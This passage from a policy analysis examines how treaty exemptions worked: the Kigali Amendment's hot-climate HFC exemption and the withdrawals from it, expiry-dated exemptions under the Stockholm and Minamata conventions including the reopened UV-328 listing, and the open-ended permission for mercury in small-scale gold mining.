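Saudi Arabia put the exemption into the negotiating text in Dubai in November 2015, according to Down To Earth's *MOP concludes with a hope to bring an amendment to phase down*. The United States welcomed the idea but wanted hot countries defined, and suggested a threshold of at least one month a year above 35°C. In Geneva the following April, the United States submitted a text that raised the threshold to two months, and read out a list of 34 countries, mostly in the Middle East and Africa. Down To Earth's *The amendment text proposed by the US allows HFC exemption* described the proposal as a response to a long-standing demand by Middle Eastern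 countries, and reported that the choice of temperature data was meant to include specific countries. The parties agreed on the exemption "in principle" at that meeting, six months before they adopted the amendment.

It is less clear whether Saudi Arabia made its consent depend on the exemption. Neither of Down To Earth's reports describes a threat to block the deal. But the parties work by consensus, so a determined Saudi objection could have held up the amendment, and the other governments had good reason to settle the point early.

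The explicit condition raised in October 2016 concerned the timetable. Kuwait, reporting for the Article 5 parties, outlined a proposal for two sets of baseline years, one for each of two groups of countries. It was conditional on developed countries cutting their HFCs by 70% by 2027 and leaving HCFCs out of their own baselines. Saudi Arabia had strong reservations about using fixed criteria to sort countries into the two groups.

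The timetable mattered far more for emissions than the exemption did. TEAP estimated that the schedule proposed by the United States, Canada and Mexico would avoid about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in Article 5 countries by 2050, compared with 26 billion under India's proposal. It had not estimated the effect of the exemption, whose terms were still open. Governments that cared mainly about the climate would therefore lose fairly little by exempting a few types of air conditioner if this helped them win earlier dates.

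### The terms of decision XXVIII/2

The parties wrote the exemption into the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which they adopted alongside the amendment. A country qualifies if it averages at least two months a year, over ten consecutive years, with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. The calculation averages daily highs across the whole territory, so a large country with very hot and cooler regions can fail the test. India did not qualify. The decision names the 34 countries that qualified, and no other country can claim the exemption.

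The exemption covers multi-split air conditioners (which run several indoor units from one outdoor unit), split ducted air conditioners, and self-contained ducted units for commercial buildings. To use it, a listed country must notify the secretariat at least a year before its freeze. The exemption lasts four years from the freeze date, and the country must notify the secretariat again if it wants an extension.

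The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) and a group that includes outside experts on hot climates must review the available alternatives every four years, starting four years after the freeze. They can recommend adding equipment to the list of exempt equipment or removing it. The parties promised a fast renewal process for cases where no feasible alternative exists. But a country can begin its first four-year term without an expert review of its claim, and the decision does not cap the amount of gas exempted.

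An exempted country must report the exempted gas separately. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Appendix III* on reporting, the import form covers only bulk gas for servicing the listed equipment, not gas already inside imported machines. For a country that imports finished air conditioners, the exemption therefore applies mainly to gas used for maintenance and repairs.

The exemption's strictest term is that the HFCs it covers are not eligible for Multilateral Fund support while it lasts. Otherwise the Fund can pay for new factory equipment, higher running costs for a limited period, patents, and training for technicians. The rule was already in an earlier draft of the exemption, the Ozone Secretariat's *Appendix III*, which listed the same 34 countries, so the hot countries knew about it before they accepted the final text. Seidel and colleagues had suggested a milder version, in which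 the Fund would first pay to remove barriers to the safe use of alternatives and then finance the conversion once the exemption ended.

### Eight notices and eight withdrawals

The Gulf states had pressed for the exemption, but their own freeze does not come until 2028. The countries that gave notice for the 2024 freeze were all African members of group 1. The Ozone Secretariat's *Notification of intention to use the HAT exemption* records when each of them withdrew and what it said. (HAT stands for high ambient temperature.)

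| Country | Withdrew | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gambia | 18 July 2024 | Will not use the exemption |
| Benin | 15 August 2024 | Work on its phase-down plan showed that it would not need the exemption |
| Senegal | 6 September 2024 | Had developed its plan and wanted funding to carry it out |
| Chad | 23 September 2024 | None recorded |
| Nigeria | 24 October 2024 | Had considered what the exemption would mean for the approval of its plan |
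| Egypt | 6 December 2024 | Does not intend to use the exemption |
| Eritrea | 1 August 2025 | Will not use the exemption while carrying out its phase-down plan |
| Guinea-Bissau | 12 September 2025 | None recorded |

Countries submit these plans, called Kigali HFC implementation plans, to the Multilateral Fund's executive committee to get money for the phase-down. Only Senegal named funding as a reason. Nigeria's concern about approval also suggests that funding mattered, since a plan gets its money through approval. Benin, by contrast, decided that it did not need the exemption.

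Suppose a country consumes 100 units of HFCs, 40 of them in the exempted types of air conditioner. Without the exemption, the Fund can help it move away from all 100. With the exemption, the country can use as much HFC as it likes in those air conditioners, but the Fund can support only the other 60 units. The more air conditioning a country has, the more it would want an exemption and the more support it would lose by claiming one. American growers, by contrast, gave up nothing in return for their methyl bromide exemptions.

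The grants were small, however. By mid-2026, the Fund had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $171.8 million, or about $1.9 million per country. If grants this small were enough to change a government's mind, the exemption can't have been worth much to that government.

The way the treaty calculates HFC limits explains why. A group 1 country's baseline is its average HFC consumption in 2020–22 plus 65% of its HCFC baseline, which allows for equipment still moving from HCFCs to HFCs. But group 1 countries used on average only 41% of their HCFC baselines in those years, according to EIA (2026), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency. Many therefore received higher limits than they needed. Of the 84 plans approved before June 2026, 69 allowed a country to consume more HFCs in 2029 than it had on average in 2020–22, even though the first cut, of 10%, applies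 by then.

Nigeria met the freeze without the exemption, but more narrowly than most of these figures suggest. Its HFC consumption rose by 25% from its 2020–22 average to 24.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, against a baseline of 25.0 million. Its revised plan goes further than the treaty requires, aiming for 17% below the baseline by 2029. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reported that the plan is backed by a national ban, due by 2030, on manufacturing equipment that uses HFCs. Guinea-Bissau also submitted a plan with a 10% reduction, one of only three in its batch to include a reduction, according to Refindustry. Both countries gave up the exemption and have funded plans to use fewer HFCs.

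Mali is on the list of 34 but did not claim the exemption, even though its reported HFC consumption in 2024 was more than four times its baseline and far above its limit. It had no approved plan either, so the wish to protect a grant does not explain its decision. The reported figures may be wrong, since the parties expected Mali either to ask for a revised baseline or to submit a plan for returning to compliance. But if Mali did need that much HFC, the exemption failed to attract a country that could have used it.

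The eight withdrawals are therefore weaker evidence for the funding rule than they seem. The rule made the exemption costly when most countries gained little from using it. The withdrawals cannot have been a response to a review finding good alternatives to the exempted equipment, because the first review is not due until 2028. Nobody has yet observed a country choosing between the Fund's money and an exemption from a limit it could not otherwise meet.

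### Ratification among the hot countries

The Kigali Amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, whereas the adjustments that changed the methyl bromide dates did not need ratification. By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, and allAfrica named the 22 that had not. Six of these are on the exemption list: Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Qatar and Sudan. Sorting all the parties by the two concessions gives the following result.

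| Concession | Parties | Ratified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption and later timetable | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Exemption only | 25 | 22 | 88% |
| Later timetable only (India) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Neither | 163 | 147 | 90% |

Of the 34 countries on the exemption list, 28 (82%) had ratified, compared with 90% of the other parties. This doesn't show that the exemption discouraged ratification, because the parties offered it to countries that were already worried about the amendment and might have ratified even less often without it. War and political instability also affect the figures. Iran told the November 2026 meeting that American and Israeli attacks on its infrastructure had delayed ratification, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*. Yemen and Afghanistan, which are not on the list, have not ratified either.

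The exemption's effect is easier to isolate in the 25 countries that have it but not the later timetable. Of these, 22 ratified the amendment, and 22 or 23 would have done so at the rate of parties with neither concession. Any effect of the exemption on ratification is too small to see in these numbers.

Among the nine countries granted both the exemption and the later timetable, Iran, Iraq and Qatar have stayed out, and others took a long time to join. Saudi Arabia, which had put the exemption into the text in 2015, became a party only in 2025, as did Pakistan, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's review *Looking back on 2025*. Their freeze was still three years away, so they lost little by waiting. India accepted the amendment with the later timetable but without the exemption. This is only one case, but India had argued for slower cuts throughout the negotiations,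 so the later dates seem the more likely reason for its consent.

Two more listed countries, Mauritania and the Central African Republic, joined in 2025, after the group 1 freeze had begun. Neither had given notice before the freeze, so they cannot have joined to obtain a first exempted term. All eight countries that gave notice have ratified the amendment, and all are still bound by it after giving up the exemption. Some may have found it easier to ratify while the exemption was available as insurance, but they did not need to use it to stay.

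A better argument for the exemption is that it helped the parties adopt the amendment at all. IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs* described a package of timetables, funding and the exemption, agreed after talks that had nearly collapsed. Nobody can tell which part of the package was decisive. But if the exemption helped even slightly, it benefited the climate, because group 1 countries gave it up and no exempted use remained to offset the gain. The later timetable does definite harm, since it lets ten countries, including some very large users, delay their cuts.

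### The choice facing group 2

Group 2 countries must give notice about a year before their 2028 freeze, or by around the start of 2027. As of May 2026, the secretariat's list included no notices from them. They must decide whether to give notice before the secretariat can set their final limits, because their baselines depend on consumption in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The parties may also consider a two-year deferral for group 2 countries whose use is growing quickly, and the 2016 decision told TEAP to review technology before the freeze for that purpose.

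A related concession on HCFCs has so far helped countries little. Article 5 parties had to cut their HCFC consumption by 67.5% by 2025. If a country using the exemption exceeded that limit because of HCFC-22 in the exempted types of air conditioner, decision XXVIII/2 let it ask the treaty's compliance committee to defer its case for 2025 and 2026. The country still had to keep to the schedule in other sectors. The concession was meant to let countries wait for better alternatives and avoid converting the same equipment twice.

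The countries most likely to want this deferral couldn't use it because it was tied so closely to the exemption. The Central African Republic exceeded its 2025 limit by 54%, but it had never given notice. The UAE's HCFC consumption in 2024 was nearly double the limit that took effect in 2025, but as a group 2 country it cannot use the exemption until 2028. The parties were supposed to consider by the end of 2026 whether to extend the deferral for two more years, but the Ozone Secretariat's annotated agenda for their November meeting has no item on this. With no country using the exemption, the deferral appears set to lapse at the end of the year.

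The November meeting did change the financial side of the choice. The parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–29, with $360 million in new money and $335 million carried over from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the previous three-year budget at a record $965 million. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported TEAP's estimate that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The agreed sum covers 41% to 57% of that estimated need.

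The shortfall may be greatest for HFCs. TEAP's first estimate, from May 2026, included at least $451 million for HCFC work and $129 million for national ozone offices and other standing activities. If the Fund paid for both in full, it would have about $115 million left for HFC projects, which TEAP expected to cost at least $702 million. The Fund could divide the money differently, and not everyone accepts that it needs so much. According to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, the United States argued in 2025 that the previous budget had been too high and that the executive committee would probably approve little more than half of it. The large carry-over partly supports this argument.

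A smaller Fund weakens the safeguard, because a country that claims the exemption gives up less money. The effect on first-stage plans may be modest, since these have been cheap so far. Oman submitted one in June 2026, which suggests the prospect of a grant still matters to at least one group 2 government. Grants will matter more from 2032, when group 2's cuts begin and countries have to convert factories and equipment on a larger scale.

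Under the funding rule, the UAE would lose no funding by claiming the exemption, because it is one of three Article 5 parties that do not request money from the Fund. It reported HFC consumption of 149 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, more than any other Article 5 party except China and over 20% more than India and Brazil combined. Because 2024 is one of its baseline years, this consumption will raise its future limit, so it may not need the exemption in 2028.

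## Exemptions with expiry dates in the Stockholm and Minamata Conventions

The hot-climate exemption runs for four years at a time and has no final end date. The Stockholm Convention and the Minamata Convention, a 2013 treaty on mercury, rely more on deadlines. A government can register for an exemption, which ends on a set date unless the parties extend it. The deadline is meant to give users time to switch to an alternative and a reason to do so.

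Only one country has ever asked to extend a Stockholm exemption, but this is weak evidence that the deadlines work. Some users were already switching before the parties set any deadline, some governments stayed outside the ban, and exemptions for several of the hardest uses last until 2036 or 2041. In 2025 the parties also reopened a finished listing to give the aircraft industry more time.

### How the deadlines work

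Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention sets up a public register of the exemptions each party has claimed. A government registers by writing to the secretariat and doesn't need anyone's approval. The registration ends five years after the ban on that chemical takes effect, unless the government names an earlier date or the parties grant an extension, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*. Some listings set their own dates. A government that wants more time has to justify its continuing need, and the parties can give it up to five more years. Article 4 doesn't limit the number of extensions.

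Once no party remains on the register for a type of exemption, no other party can claim it, and a late applicant has to persuade the parties to amend the treaty. InforMEA's *Exemptions* records that the parties have used this rule to close the exemption for lindane as a treatment for head lice and scabies, and several exemptions for the industrial chemical PFOS.

Exemptions under Article 6 of the Minamata Convention run from the phase-out date that the treaty sets for each product or process. A government must register for an exemption when it joins the treaty or, for a newly added product, by the time the addition takes effect for that government, and must explain why it needs the exemption. The parties can extend an exemption once.

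| | Stockholm, Article 4 | Minamata, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | The ban on the chemical takes effect | The phase-out date |
| First period | Five years by default | Up to five years |
| Extensions | Up to five years each, with no limit on their number | One, of up to five years |
| Final limit | None | Ten years after the phase-out date |
| New registrations | Close when no party remains registered | Close after five years, unless another party has an extension |

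The Minamata limit looks much stricter, but it doesn't cover several difficult uses, and small-scale gold mining has separate rules. According to Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series, the product annex excludes products essential for military use and civil protection, vaccines that contain the preservative thiomersal, and products for traditional or religious practices. It also excludes some switches, lamps and measuring devices that have no feasible mercury-free replacement. These are scope exclusions, so they have no deadline. In 2025, by contrast, Stockholm Convention negotiators included military uses in a ban and gave them exemptions, most with end dates.

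The final limit is also untested, so nobody can yet know whether governments will respect it when a user still isn't ready. The original annex set 2020 as the phase-out date for its banned products, so a first exemption could last until 2025 and an extended one until 2030. A government can also avoid the deadline for a newly added product by not accepting the addition. The secretariat of the Minamata Convention (2026) told governments in a letter that the latest changes to the product annex take effect on 23 March 2027, but only for parties that have not refused them. Parties that made a special declaration when they joined are bound only if they ratify the changes.

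### What the 2025 listings exempted

At their meeting in Geneva in April and May 2025, the Stockholm parties listed chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals. Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) make plastics flexible and durable. Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (long-chain PFCAs) repel water, oil and dirt. The review committee had already examined the uses of all three and recommended some exemptions, but governments asked for many more at the meeting.

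*BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reported that the draft decision on chlorpyrifos contained 14 exemptions for farming, 11 of which went beyond the committee's proposals. A working group tried to shorten the list. Governments that wanted exemptions explained why the alternatives were not good enough for their farmers. Others replied that countries with similar conditions had already banned chlorpyrifos or were using alternatives on the same crops.

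The negotiators agreed not to exempt farming as a whole and restricted each crop exemption to named pests. The final text, in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag van Stockholm inzake persistente organische verontreinigende stoffen* (2026), still has exemptions for 18 crops, including rice, wheat, maize, cotton and soya. The other four of the 22 exemptions cover use against leaf-cutting ants, locusts, cattle ticks, and insects in the wooden foundations of buildings. The text lists ten kinds of pest for soya alone, so the restriction may not change much for a soya farmer.

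India had opposed listing chlorpyrifos and said it would need exemptions for MCCPs because it lacked affordable alternatives. China and Singapore said MCCPs were hard to trace through supply chains. Russia questioned the case for listing MCCPs and opposed listing long-chain PFCAs outright.

The European Union wanted a broader ban on chlorinated paraffins but also asked for more exemptions. The Council of the European Union had decided to seek them for defence and aerospace uses such as coatings, lubricants and ammunition, arguing that these heavily regulated sectors needed longer to switch. At the end of the meeting, the EU asked other parties to stop proposing exemptions that the review committee had not examined. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), an observer recalled that the EU had just obtained defence exemptions for medium-chain chlorinated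 paraffins in the same negotiations.

The length of the exemptions varied widely.

| Exempted use | Latest end date |
|---|---|
| Chlorpyrifos, all 22 exemptions | Five years after the ban takes effect |
| MCCPs in flexible PVC, conveyor belts, sealants and leather | Five years after the ban takes effect |
| MCCPs in metalworking fluids | 2036 |
| MCCPs in replacement parts for vehicles, medical devices, aircraft and defence equipment | End of the article's service life or 2041, whichever is earlier |
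| MCCPs in pyrotechnic defence devices and heat-protective coatings for defence equipment | 2041 |
| MCCPs in paint for repairing space and defence equipment | End of the equipment's service life, with a review by 2041 |
| Long-chain PFCAs in parts for discontinued vehicles and semiconductors for ship repairs | End of the article's service life or 2041, whichever is earlier |

The exemption for repair paint has no fixed end date. The parties have to review it by 2041, but they could let it continue for as long as the equipment lasts. Farmers received five years, while makers of weapons and vehicle parts received up to about fifteen. Vehicles and military equipment stay in service for decades, which explains some of the difference. Defence ministries and large manufacturers may also have more influence, and the negotiating record isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

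The exemptions probably made the listings easier to adopt, especially for chlorpyrifos. But India, China and Russia conceded little by allowing the decisions, since a new listing doesn't bind any of them until that country ratifies it. The EU committed itself to more by consenting, because a new listing binds it automatically unless it refuses within a year.

Once a listing includes an exemption, any party can register for it, even one that didn't ask for it in the negotiations. In early 2026 the South African government, which had already banned chlorpyrifos at home, asked its industries which of the new exemptions they needed. An exemption that persuades one government to accept the ban can therefore add users in countries that would have accepted the ban without it, which is the drawback described in the earlier arithmetic of participation.

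### How the parties reopened the UV-328 listing

UV-328 protects paints and plastics from sunlight. Switzerland proposed it for listing in 2020, and in May 2023 the parties listed it for elimination, with exemptions in five sectors, including motor vehicles and medical equipment. Aircraft received no exemption. The airline industry had told the review committee that it was already replacing UV-328 in its water-seal tapes and adhesives.

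The industry association was wrong, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. After the listing, UV-328 turned up in tapes and adhesives on nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained 8 or 9 grams, for a total of about 35 kilograms across all of them, while world production in 2021 was more than 1,000 tonnes.

Ethiopia, whose state airline is the largest in Africa, proposed a new exemption on 25 October 2024 and sent more information in January, according to ChemRadar's *Ethiopia Proposes Amendment to Annex A of Stockholm Convention* (2025). It asked for the exemption to last five years. No party had ever tried to add an exemption to a listing that had already been adopted. The ban took effect on 26 February 2025, two months before the parties could discuss the proposal.

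The case for the exemption rested on how manufacturers build and certify aircraft. One expert at the meeting pointed out that an aircraft has thousands of parts and that the companies making them seldom disclose their chemical formulas. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore believe it had stopped using UV-328 while a distant supplier still put it in a tape. The manufacturer also has to show that a new adhesive meets aviation safety rules before using it. Without the exemption, countries waiting for new aircraft might have broken the treaty by accepting delivery.

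Critics worried much more about the precedent than about 35 kilograms of UV-328. In a submission with an Alaskan campaign group, IPEN (2025) argued that if parties could reopen a listing, no listing would be final. It said companies that had paid for alternatives would lose out to those that had waited, and fewer would invest next time. IPEN pointed out that the aerospace industry had taken part in the review from the start, with several chances to test its products. Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Down To Earth that the proposal called into question the credibility of the treaty and its decisions.

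IPEN had weaker evidence that aircraft no longer needed UV-328. IPEN noted that no company had applied to keep using the chemical in the EU after authorisation became compulsory in 2020, so use there had to stop by 27 November 2023. But companies need EU authorisation only to use a chemical in Europe, not to import parts that already contain it. Fifteen months after the 2023 deadline, the EU declared that it was unable to accept the UV-328 ban. There was still a use for the chemical that companies either didn't know about or didn't have to report.

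The critics' concern about incentives matters when companies think they are likely to get more time. Suppose a company can switch in time at a cost of 10, or do nothing and lose 50 if its exemption ends. If the chance of getting more time is r, waiting has an expected cost of 50 × (1 − r), ignoring the later cost of switching. Waiting is therefore cheaper once r exceeds 80%. A single exception for a few kilograms should leave most companies' estimates of r well below that level, but an industry whose products dozens of governments are waiting for might reasonably estimate its chances as higher.

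Governments disagreed even about whether a working group should discuss the proposal. Colombia, Kyrgyzstan and Mexico opposed it. Switzerland said that alternatives for these uses already existed and that the quantities were minimal. According to EU Monitor, the EU supported Ethiopia on the condition that the exemption was as short as possible and no longer than five years.

The parties eventually adopted two linked decisions. The first exempts the use of UV-328 in certain tapes, adhesives and coatings on aircraft until the end of 2030, but not the production of more UV-328 for this purpose. The second strongly urges parties not to add exemptions this way again once the review committee and the parties have considered a chemical. It also asks countries that use the exemption to report every year on quantities, applications and progress towards stopping, and asks the committee to assess the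 reports.

These reporting terms are stricter than those for an ordinary exemption, which may discourage some later requests. But the parties only urged one another not to make such requests, and any party can still propose another amendment under the treaty. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) gave parties formal notice of the new exemption on 9 October 2025, which started the usual one-year wait. A country bound by the 2023 listing therefore had no aircraft exemption for more than nineteen months.

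### Staying outside a listing

During those months, the surest way to take legal delivery of the aircraft was to stay outside the UV-328 ban. Six parties refused the listing within the year allowed: Ethiopia, the EU, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Kingdom (United Nations, *Entry into force of amendments to Annex A*, 2025). The EU and Norway sent their refusals in the last two days before the ban took effect (United Nations, *European Union*, 2025; United Nations, *Norway*, 2025).

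Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that several parties had refused because of the aircraft problem. This is the best evidence that governments stay out of a ban when it lacks an exemption they need, but the aircraft problem doesn't clearly explain all six refusals. Ethiopia, the EU and Norway refused only UV-328. Singapore and Thailand also refused a flame retardant listed at the same meeting, and the United Kingdom refused all three of that year's listings, including the pesticide methoxychlor.

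The parties listed methoxychlor without any exemptions, and only the United Kingdom refused the listing. A strict ban evidently doesn't deter governments when few of them still need the chemical. The parties listed UV-328 with exemptions in five sectors, but six still refused the listing because the exemptions left out a use that mattered to several governments.

In 2023 the industry had said that it didn't need an aircraft exemption, so the parties had not turned one down. The exemption came after the refusals, which probably strengthened Ethiopia's case. A government that stays outside has no treaty obligations for any use of UV-328, whereas one that joins with an exemption has to end the other uses and is asked to report. For the remaining parties, accepting a few grams per aircraft was a small concession for bringing the EU under the ban. Norway was in an awkward position because it warned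 the meeting about setting a precedent two months after refusing the listing.

A refusal can be temporary, because a party can withdraw it at any time. The EU and Norway each said they were "currently" unable to accept the UV-328 listing. New Zealand refused the 2009 listings in August 2010 and withdrew its refusal in December 2016, according to the University of Oregon. The refusal lasted more than six years, longer than a standard exemption, and New Zealand didn't have to justify the delay to the other parties. The United Nations' *European Union* (2016) records that the EU also withdrew an earlier refusal in 2016.

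Governments bound only when they ratify can take even longer. China ratified a set of 2015 listings on 8 March 2023, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's legal database. Those listings had taken effect for most parties in December 2016, so a standard five-year exemption would have ended in December 2021. By waiting to ratify, China had about eighteen months more than an exemption would have given it. Down To Earth reported that India implemented its first set of later listings only in 2021, and that the set covered seven of the 33 chemicals then on the elimination list.

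For these governments, an expiry date has no legal force until they join the ban. They don't always delay. South Korea, which has the same right to wait, accepted further amendments in April 2026, and they took effect for it that July, according to the United Nations' *République de Corée : acceptation d'amendements à l'annexe A* (2026). South Korea is also the only country to have used the formal extension process.

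### What happened at the deadlines

South Korea asked for more time to use firefighting foams containing PFOA and PFOS in installed systems for liquid fuel fires. Its exemption was due to end in June 2026, and the government had decided to replace the foams but had not finished. Many parties worried about the precedent, and some wanted to make sure the extension applied only to South Korea. The parties first debated the request on 30 April 2025, and on 2 May they extended the exemption to June 2030, a year earlier than South Korea said it had originally requested.

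The Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register* lists no other country that has used this process. This may be because nearly all users switched before their exemptions ended. It could also be because users continued without telling anyone, or because their governments had never registered an exemption or joined the ban. South Korea's request and Ethiopia's amendment both succeeded, so past refusals can't explain the lack of requests.

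The closed exemptions are similarly ambiguous. The end of the lindane exemption shows only that no party was still registered for it. Doctors may have moved to other treatments years earlier, or pharmacies in some countries may have gone on selling lindane without their governments knowing. National reports could help to settle this, but many are missing. The fifth reports were due in August 2022, and in May 2025 the parties were still urging some governments to send theirs. Up to 95% of parties had submitted a first national plan for implementing the treaty, but fewer had updated their plans to cover chemicals listed later. The UV-328 case also showed that manufacturers may not know what is in their own products.

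At least one party gave up an exemption long before its deadline. The treaty allows registered parties to recycle products containing certain brominated flame retardants until 2030 at the latest. The EU withdrew its registration for some of these exemptions in November 2019, according to pinfa, a trade body for makers of other flame retardants. The EU had adopted a new regulation on persistent pollutants earlier that year. The deadline was still more than ten years away, so the EU's own law is a more likely cause of the withdrawal. Chlorpyrifos may follow the same pattern, since many countries had banned it before the treaty did.

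Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily liquids used mainly to insulate electrical equipment, are a harder test because the equipment is expensive to replace. The original treaty let countries keep existing PCB equipment in use until 2025 and gave them until 2028 to dispose of the waste safely. At the 2025 meeting many governments reported progress, but others doubted they could meet the deadlines, and Kazakhstan suggested extensions. The parties instead urged one another to meet their obligations. DDT use, by contrast, fell steeply without any deadline.

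A lack of money seems to explain much of the difficulty with PCBs. A government has to find old transformers, test their oil, buy new equipment and destroy the waste. The Global Environment Facility, which funds the Stockholm Convention's work in developing countries, set aside $413 million for it in its latest budget round. The estimated funding needed for all persistent pollutants in 2026–30 was about $18.3 billion. The periods differ and governments may have overstated their needs, but the gap is so large that many countries could miss a deadline they intended to meet.

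The deadlines probably help most where users already have an affordable alternative and would otherwise put off switching. Showing this would require comparing users who face a deadline with similar users who do not, and chlorpyrifos will allow a rough comparison. COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*, a briefing from an association that supports agricultural trade, gives 9 October 2026 as the ban's start date, so the exemptions end in October 2031 unless the parties extend them. India can stay outside the ban indefinitely. If it does, and farmers in registered countries give up chlorpyrifos sooner than Indian farmers growing the same crops, the deadline may be part of the reason. If both groups switch at about the same pace, the cause is more likely to be cheaper alternatives, resistant pests or the demands of foreign buyers.

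## Mercury in small-scale gold mining: a use managed, not banned

The Minamata Convention's exemptions for mercury products end within ten years of the phase-out date, but the treaty sets no end date for the largest use of mercury, small-scale gold mining. Miners can keep using mercury for as long as their governments allow it. A government with a significant amount of this mining has to write a plan for reducing mercury use, but it decides for itself whether the amount is significant.

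Miners seem to use about as much mercury now as they did before the treaty. A ban might not have worked better, because several countries had already tried one and their miners kept using mercury. But there is little evidence that mining countries would have refused to join a treaty that banned this use.

### How mercury captures gold

A miner mixes liquid mercury with crushed ore, or with the heavy material left after washing the ore. The mercury binds to specks of gold and forms a soft lump called an amalgam. The miner then heats the amalgam until the mercury evaporates, leaving the gold. Some mercury escapes as vapour, and some stays in the waste and can reach rivers and fish.

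GEF GOLD, an international programme that promotes mercury-free mining, describes mining with mercury as cheap, fast and easy to set up. Gold traders supply the mercury and then buy the gold, so a miner may not need cash to start.

The same features make the practice hard to police. IPEN's *Mercury Treaty COP 4 Interventions* estimates that 14 to 19 million people work in small-scale gold mining, mostly in remote areas. Mercury is also so dense that a kilogram fits in an espresso cup.

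Figures for the sector's share of mercury pollution are rough and mostly old. GEF GOLD put it at 35%. Yang (2015), in *The Minamata Convention on Mercury and the Future of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reported that small-scale gold mining and fossil fuels together produced almost three quarters of emissions to the air. In the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/8* (2025), the parties still described gold mining as the largest human source of mercury emissions but gave no percentage.

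### What Article 7 requires

Under Article 7, a party with small-scale gold mining must take steps to reduce, and where feasible eliminate, the use of mercury and its release into the environment. The article doesn't define "feasible" or set a deadline.

A party that determines that this mining is "more than insignificant" on its territory must also notify the secretariat, submit a national action plan within three years of giving notice or joining the treaty, whichever is later, and review its progress every three years after that. In 2012 Nigeria urged negotiators to discuss whether this threshold needed criteria, since the duty to write a plan depended on it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 June* (2012). The final text contains no criteria.

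By the end of May 2025, 51 parties, a third of the treaty's membership, had given notice, according to the Minamata Convention secretariat's note *Matters for consideration by the Conference of the Parties* (2025). They did so even though governments apply the test themselves and giving notice brings extra work. Funding probably helped. The Global Environment Facility has paid for 50 countries to develop plans, and a country that has signed the treaty but not joined must give notice to get this money.

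The permission to use mercury in small-scale gold mining works more like a scope exclusion than an exemption, because no government has to register for it, justify a quantity or renew it. A government must draw up a plan once it gives notice that its mining is more than insignificant, but the use can continue without notice. A government that wrongly calls its mining insignificant therefore keeps the permission and avoids the plan.

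The plan itself must set targets for reducing mercury, and each government chooses its own. It must also include a public health strategy, steps to bring miners into the formal economy, and measures against the diversion of mercury from other uses. And it must include actions to eliminate four especially harmful practices:

- Adding mercury to all the ore, which uses far more mercury than adding it to a concentrate.
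- Burning amalgam in the open, without a retort (a closed vessel that captures the vapour).
- Burning amalgam in residential areas.
- Treating mercury-contaminated material with cyanide, another way to extract gold, without first removing the mercury.

This puts the most harmful practices first. A miner who stops all four can still use mercury under the treaty indefinitely.

### Legal imports for a permitted use

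The treaty bans new mercury mines and gives parties 15 years to close existing ones. It also restricts trade. As Yang explains, an exporter needs the importing party's informed consent, and the importer must either use the mercury for a purpose the treaty allows or store it safely. A party that imports from a non-member needs a certificate that the mercury doesn't come from a prohibited source, such as a mercury mine or a closed chlorine plant.

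Small-scale gold mining is an allowed use of mercury because Article 7 doesn't ban it. An importing government can cut off the legal supply by refusing consent to imports. If it consents, the treaty doesn't limit how much mercury can be imported.

Campaigners had asked for such a limit. The Zero Mercury Working Group's *UNEP INC 5 ASGM Fact Sheet*, written for the last round of negotiations, argued that imports should match each country's action plan and that exporting countries should act as gatekeepers, since trade should be easier to control there than in mining regions. The final text gave exporters part of this role through the consent rule, but it didn't require imports to match the plans.

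### The negotiation, 2009–2013

Governments decided in February 2009 to negotiate a binding mercury treaty, which could also include voluntary measures. They held five sessions between June 2010 and January 2013.

By the end of the fourth session, in Uruguay in mid-2012, delegates had agreed on the duty to reduce mercury in gold mining and eliminate it where feasible. They had not agreed on trade, and the draft contained three options:

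1. Prohibit trade in mercury for small-scale gold mining, possibly with an exemption that a country could claim.
2. Allow the trade if action was under way to eliminate the worst practices.
3. Prohibit the trade only with countries that had chosen to ban the use themselves.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that two regional groups, which it doesn't name, supported banning mercury in gold mining except where a country held an exemption. Mining countries would then have had to claim the exemption, as they do for mercury products. In the separate talks on products and industrial processes, the European Union and the Philippines wanted any exemptions to be few, limited in time and subject to strict review. If negotiators had combined these two ideas, the use of mercury in gold mining would have had an end date.

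Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the 2012 gold talks names no mining country that opposed a ban and reports no threat to stay out of the treaty. Money was a more visible condition. Latin American and Caribbean countries wanted the means to carry out any controls, and one disputed paragraph would have made the duties on gold mining depend on financial and technical help.

At 2:40 in the morning on the last day of the talks, the chair presented a final compromise on the preamble, funding and compliance, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 January 2013* (2013). Gold mining was evidently not holding up the treaty by then. But delegates had already dropped the idea of an outright ban on mercury in small-scale gold mining, so this is weak evidence of how mining countries would have reacted to one.

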